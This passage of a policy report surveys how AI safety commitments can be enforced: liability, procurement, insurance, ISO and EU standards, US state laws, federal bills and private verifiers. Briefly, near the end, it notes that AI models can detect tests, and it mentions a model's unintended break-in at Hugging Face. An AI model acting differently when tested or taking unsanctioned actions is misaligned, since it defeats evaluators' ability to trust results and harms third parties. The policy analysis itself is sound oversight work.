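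Older laws can also make a promise binding. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. The risk of a shareholder suit has grown for Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But these laws punish false statements, so they are hard to use against vague ones, and a company that promised only "appropriate testing" would be safer in court than one that named its tests.

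Governments can set conditions as customers without passing a new law. Cloud companies go through FedRAMP's security assessment because they normally need it to sell to federal agencies. If agencies required proof of biology tests, the developer in the example could lose its government contracts. But a government buyer may want fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

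A private customer could write the same condition into its contract. A hospital group might insist on seeing the auditor's report and on being able to cancel if the developer skipped a promised test. Few customers have enough bargaining power for this. In Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, Dave Garland, who runs the investment arm of the National Association of Realtors, complains that older industries must absorb "100% of the liability" for systems they can neither control nor fully audit. (Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI, so the complaint supports its case.)

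An insurer could refuse to cover the developer, or charge it more, until it ran the tests. Insurers have raised safety standards this way before. American fire insurers helped fund a laboratory that tested electrical products in the 1890s and later became UL Solutions. For AI, insurers have no long record of claims to help them set prices, and Fathom adds that they lack credible outside evaluations. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to check it. Insurers also couldn't cover the losses from a pandemic.

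If someone used the model to make a biological weapon, the victims could sue its developer. The company's own framework would help their case, because it would show that the company knew which tests a careful developer should run. Damages could far exceed any fine. But the victims would have to prove that the model made a difference, and the company might go bankrupt before paying them all.

Customers, investors and staff might also leave a company that skipped its tests, if they heard about it. In this example the auditor knows, but may have promised to keep it confidential. Buyers also struggle to tell a thorough check from a badge the vendor paid for. Garland says his first question about any claim of independent validation is "validated by whom, and under whose financial leverage?"

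### Who writes the standards

Most technical standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI. A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international bodies whose members are national standards organisations, developed it. A company that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself. The controls and audits work much like those of ISO/IEC 27001, and the certificate also lasts three years, but ISO/IEC 42001 has fewer controls, with 38.

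The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept. Suppose two certified developers each have a model that scores well above human experts on a virology test. One releases its model after a manager signs a risk assessment, and the other withholds its model because it considers the danger too great. Both could keep their certificates, because the certifier checks whether each company followed its process, not whether it made the right decision. The developers could also release a dozen more models before the certificates expired, and the certifier wouldn't have to test any of them.

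The certificate is still useful to a customer who wants to know whether anyone at the company is responsible for AI risks and whether staff record their decisions. Since July 2025, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certifiers.

European harmonised standards have more legal force. The European Commission asks standards organisations to turn a law's general duties into technical requirements. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company which follows it complies with the matching part of the law. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

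In 2023 the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and released their first draft for public comment, on quality management, in October 2025. The delay was a main reason why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which will now apply to uses such as hiring from December 2027. These standards cover high-risk systems, not frontier models. Frontier developers can use the EU's code of practice until a harmonised standard for their models exists.

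Anyone checking a company against a standard also needs to read it, but ISO and its European counterparts normally sell theirs. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest in free access to harmonised standards outweighed the reasons for charging for them, because they form part of EU law.

In the United States, CAISI tests models and writes guidelines, but it can't make developers follow them, and no law guarantees that it will continue to exist. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have formally established it in the Commerce Department, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Legislators can give voluntary guidelines force by referring to them in laws. Texas, for example, allows a company accused of breaking the state's AI law to defend itself by showing that it substantially followed guidance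 from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. California requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, but lets them decide how far to follow them.

### The laws on the books

American states first tried to hold developers responsible for harm. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

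| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Close to California's | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Much the same | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
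| Outside audit | None | None | Required from 2028 | No full audit; the code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only the Attorney General can sue | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

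An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, so the thresholds measure how much computing went into training. Developers can calculate this figure before a model is finished, which makes it convenient to use in law. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and handles risk from its internal use of a model. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. That rule addresses the unannounced revisions Zhu found. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

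But the company writes the framework it has to follow. If the developer in the example had never promised biology tests, skipping them might not have broken the law. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. An audit in Illinois makes it more likely that someone will discover a broken promise, but it doesn't strengthen the promises themselves.

The EU avoids part of this problem because the duties it imposes don't depend on what a company promises. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's code of practice, which outside experts drafted, requires companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test for serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Meta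 refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act.

The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that none of the three state laws gives to state officials. However, the public sees less of the evidence in Europe because companies send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office.

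California may soon go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, a report that Newsom commissioned and released on November 18 calls for mandatory safety standards and independent monitors inside AI companies. Under its recommendations, the state could also issue emergency shutdown orders and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on them starting in January.

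### The proposals in Congress

No American federal law sets safety rules for frontier models. The longest-running attempt began with the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft in June. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the part on frontier models took seven weeks to become a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that bill as pending before House committees. Trahan outlined a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

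The July version bases its requirements on a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All developers of frontier models would have to publish a report on each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have a yearly outside audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to assess them continuously.

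If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have three days to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days after a written finding, and could renew the 90-day suspension if a new finding justified it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, about 9% of daily revenue for the company with $40 billion in annual revenue, and deliberate defiance would be a crime.

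The July bill would also have closed a gap in the state laws by requiring developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody had been hurt. Its safety test is harder to check, because an IVO would have to judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two assessors could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions if only one of them counted a possible cancer cure among the benefits.

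The hardest political question was whether federal law should override state law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but argues that it does more harm than good because it overrides so many state laws. Conservatives objected too. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner) quotes Representative Chip Roy of Texas calling federal override a "non-starter". The July bill narrowed the override to state rules on catastrophic risk, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The November revision dropped the override and let states go further.

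*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer, stricter proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It is still a discussion draft, published on December 2, and Maloy is its only Republican backer.

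On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. It wants Congress to adopt the common features of the three state laws and then override state rules on the same risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces the blueprint and critiques it in detail.

| Proposal | Before release | Who checks | Can the government stop a model? | Stronger state laws |
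|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developer publishes a report | Auditors, and IVOs for the largest developers | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | IVOs | Yes | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required | IVOs | Yes, by refusing approval | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act | Model must meet government standards | Government evaluators | Yes | Allowed |
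| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI must evaluate the most capable models | CAISI and certified private assessors | No | Overridden |

Under the blueprint, CAISI would recommend changes but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to deploy the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not a single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim, but she points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. For example, if three companies finished models in the same month and CAISI had staff to test only one, the other two could be released without its testing. She suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs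 late.

She also warns that Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for dangers such as recursive self-improvement. Developers could therefore be free of the state rules before the federal ones worked.

The SAFE AI Act also has a timing problem, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

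*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both rely on IVOs, and Fathom reports that bills to create them have advanced in Virginia and Connecticut. In this model, a government chooses an outcome, for example that a chatbot should not help people make biological weapons. It licenses private organisations, the IVOs, to work out how to test for that outcome, and developers hire one of them. If a test stops working, an IVO can replace it without waiting for a new law.

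Supporters think this would let oversight keep up with the technology. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, who wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could also pay specialists more than the government does.

Some versions reward developers for taking part. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass, would originally have let certified developers use their certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries caused by their models. Suppose a company expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year, and a certificate would halve that. Verification would then be worth up to $25 million a year to the company, even if no law required it.

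Protection from lawsuits might leave someone harmed by a certified model with no compensation, even if the developer had known about a danger that the verifier missed. The developer would also have less reason to do more than the certificate required. A milder version would let a court treat the certificate as evidence of care, which the victim could rebut. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act describes enforcement through fines and mentions no protection from lawsuits, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors".

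The most serious criticism is that verifiers would compete by being lenient. If one verifier demands six weeks of testing and another demands two, a developer in a hurry has a good reason to choose the second. The strict verifier then loses income and may relax its own tests. Liability protection would make this worse, because a certificate from the lenient verifier would give the developer the same protection in court.

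Assessments can be unreliable when a company chooses and pays its own assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The US government had recognised Moody's as a rating agency, so a licence alone doesn't prevent the problem.

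Freedman proposes holding verifiers responsible for results. A verifier could lose its licence, or pay part of the damages, if a model it approved caused harm. This should work for common harms such as fraud, where a lenient verifier would soon have a visibly bad record. It works less well for catastrophes, since a careless verifier might approve models for ten years before one of them contributed to a disaster. For those risks, a regulator could repeat a sample of each verifier's tests, or assign verifiers to developers at random, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

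The July FRONTIER Act barred verifiers from making material misrepresentations and required a congressional watchdog to report every year on their independence. It left the rules on conflicts of interest to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates that post.

Khan questions whether private verifiers are necessary. Governments use private verifiers when there are too many products for officials to examine, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators would not depend on those companies for income and could use classified information more easily, but they might struggle to hire enough experts. Khan thinks a mixture of government and private evaluators could make sense as the number of models grows.

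### Binding rules now, or voluntary standards first

Rep. Sara Jacobs argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". The record of voluntary commitments supports her, since the companies that broke their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework faced no penalty. A company that spends an extra month on tests may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a careful developer could benefit from a rule that binds its rivals.

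People who prefer to start with voluntary standards reply that nobody can enforce a rule against a danger that nobody knows how to measure. Freedman says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work. Khan, who does not oppose regulation, says of OpenAI's blueprint that researchers have no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. A voluntary standard lets companies try a method, find its faults and replace it within weeks. The card industry's security rules also began as a private agreement.

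The need for better measurements is a good reason to be careful about writing capability limits into law, but many useful rules don't depend on such measurements. A government can already require developers to keep logs, report stolen weights, record which model they tested and let an auditor confirm that the promised tests took place. The payment card industry backed its private rules with penalties, but frontier developers face nothing comparable for ignoring a voluntary standard.

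Binding rules could still lock in a poor test. Companies would then work to pass it, and might stop looking for dangers it didn't cover. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI models can detect tests even if nobody programs them to.

Legislators can reduce this danger by putting the duty in the law and leaving the method to a body that can change it. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on ordinary roads, and European regulators then added road tests to the official ones. For AI, evaluators could keep some test questions secret and replace them often. Changing a binding rule takes time, because American agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary 180 days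 to write the main rules, which is quick for a government but long enough for a developer to release one or two new models.

The cost to small companies depends on which duties the law applies to them. A $500,000 audit would be trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Obernolte and Trahan responded by tying the heavier duties to revenue and spending, and California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Khan still sees a barrier to competition, since a growing company would face the whole cost just as it tried to compete with the leaders. Phasing in the duties over a year or two, or paying for a company's first audit with public money, would lower that barrier.

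Exempting small companies also leaves a gap, because a developer with 100 employees could train a dangerous model cheaply or remove the safeguards from someone else's open-weight model. The July FRONTIER Act let officials raise its size thresholds but, according to the summary, not lower them. A better rule might exempt small companies from paperwork but still make them test for the worst dangers if their models performed as well as the leading developers' models.

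The people with the most technical knowledge mostly work for the companies a standard would govern. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements of recursive self-improvement with developers. Khan warns that if companies effectively write the benchmarks, they also decide what counts as dangerous, even if the law looks neutral.

Anthropic's recent proposals show why people worry. In June the company called for a regime like aviation's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those figures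 are close to the ones in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, so they don't by themselves make the draft weak. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law. A company spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies". Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of it.

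Shutting companies out would produce worse standards, because regulators would lose the help of people who know how the models work and how staff might evade a rule. Khan suggests letting companies contribute while a public body publishes the methods, has outsiders test those methods and makes the final decisions. Critics could then object to a weak draft rule without relying on a leak to learn about it.
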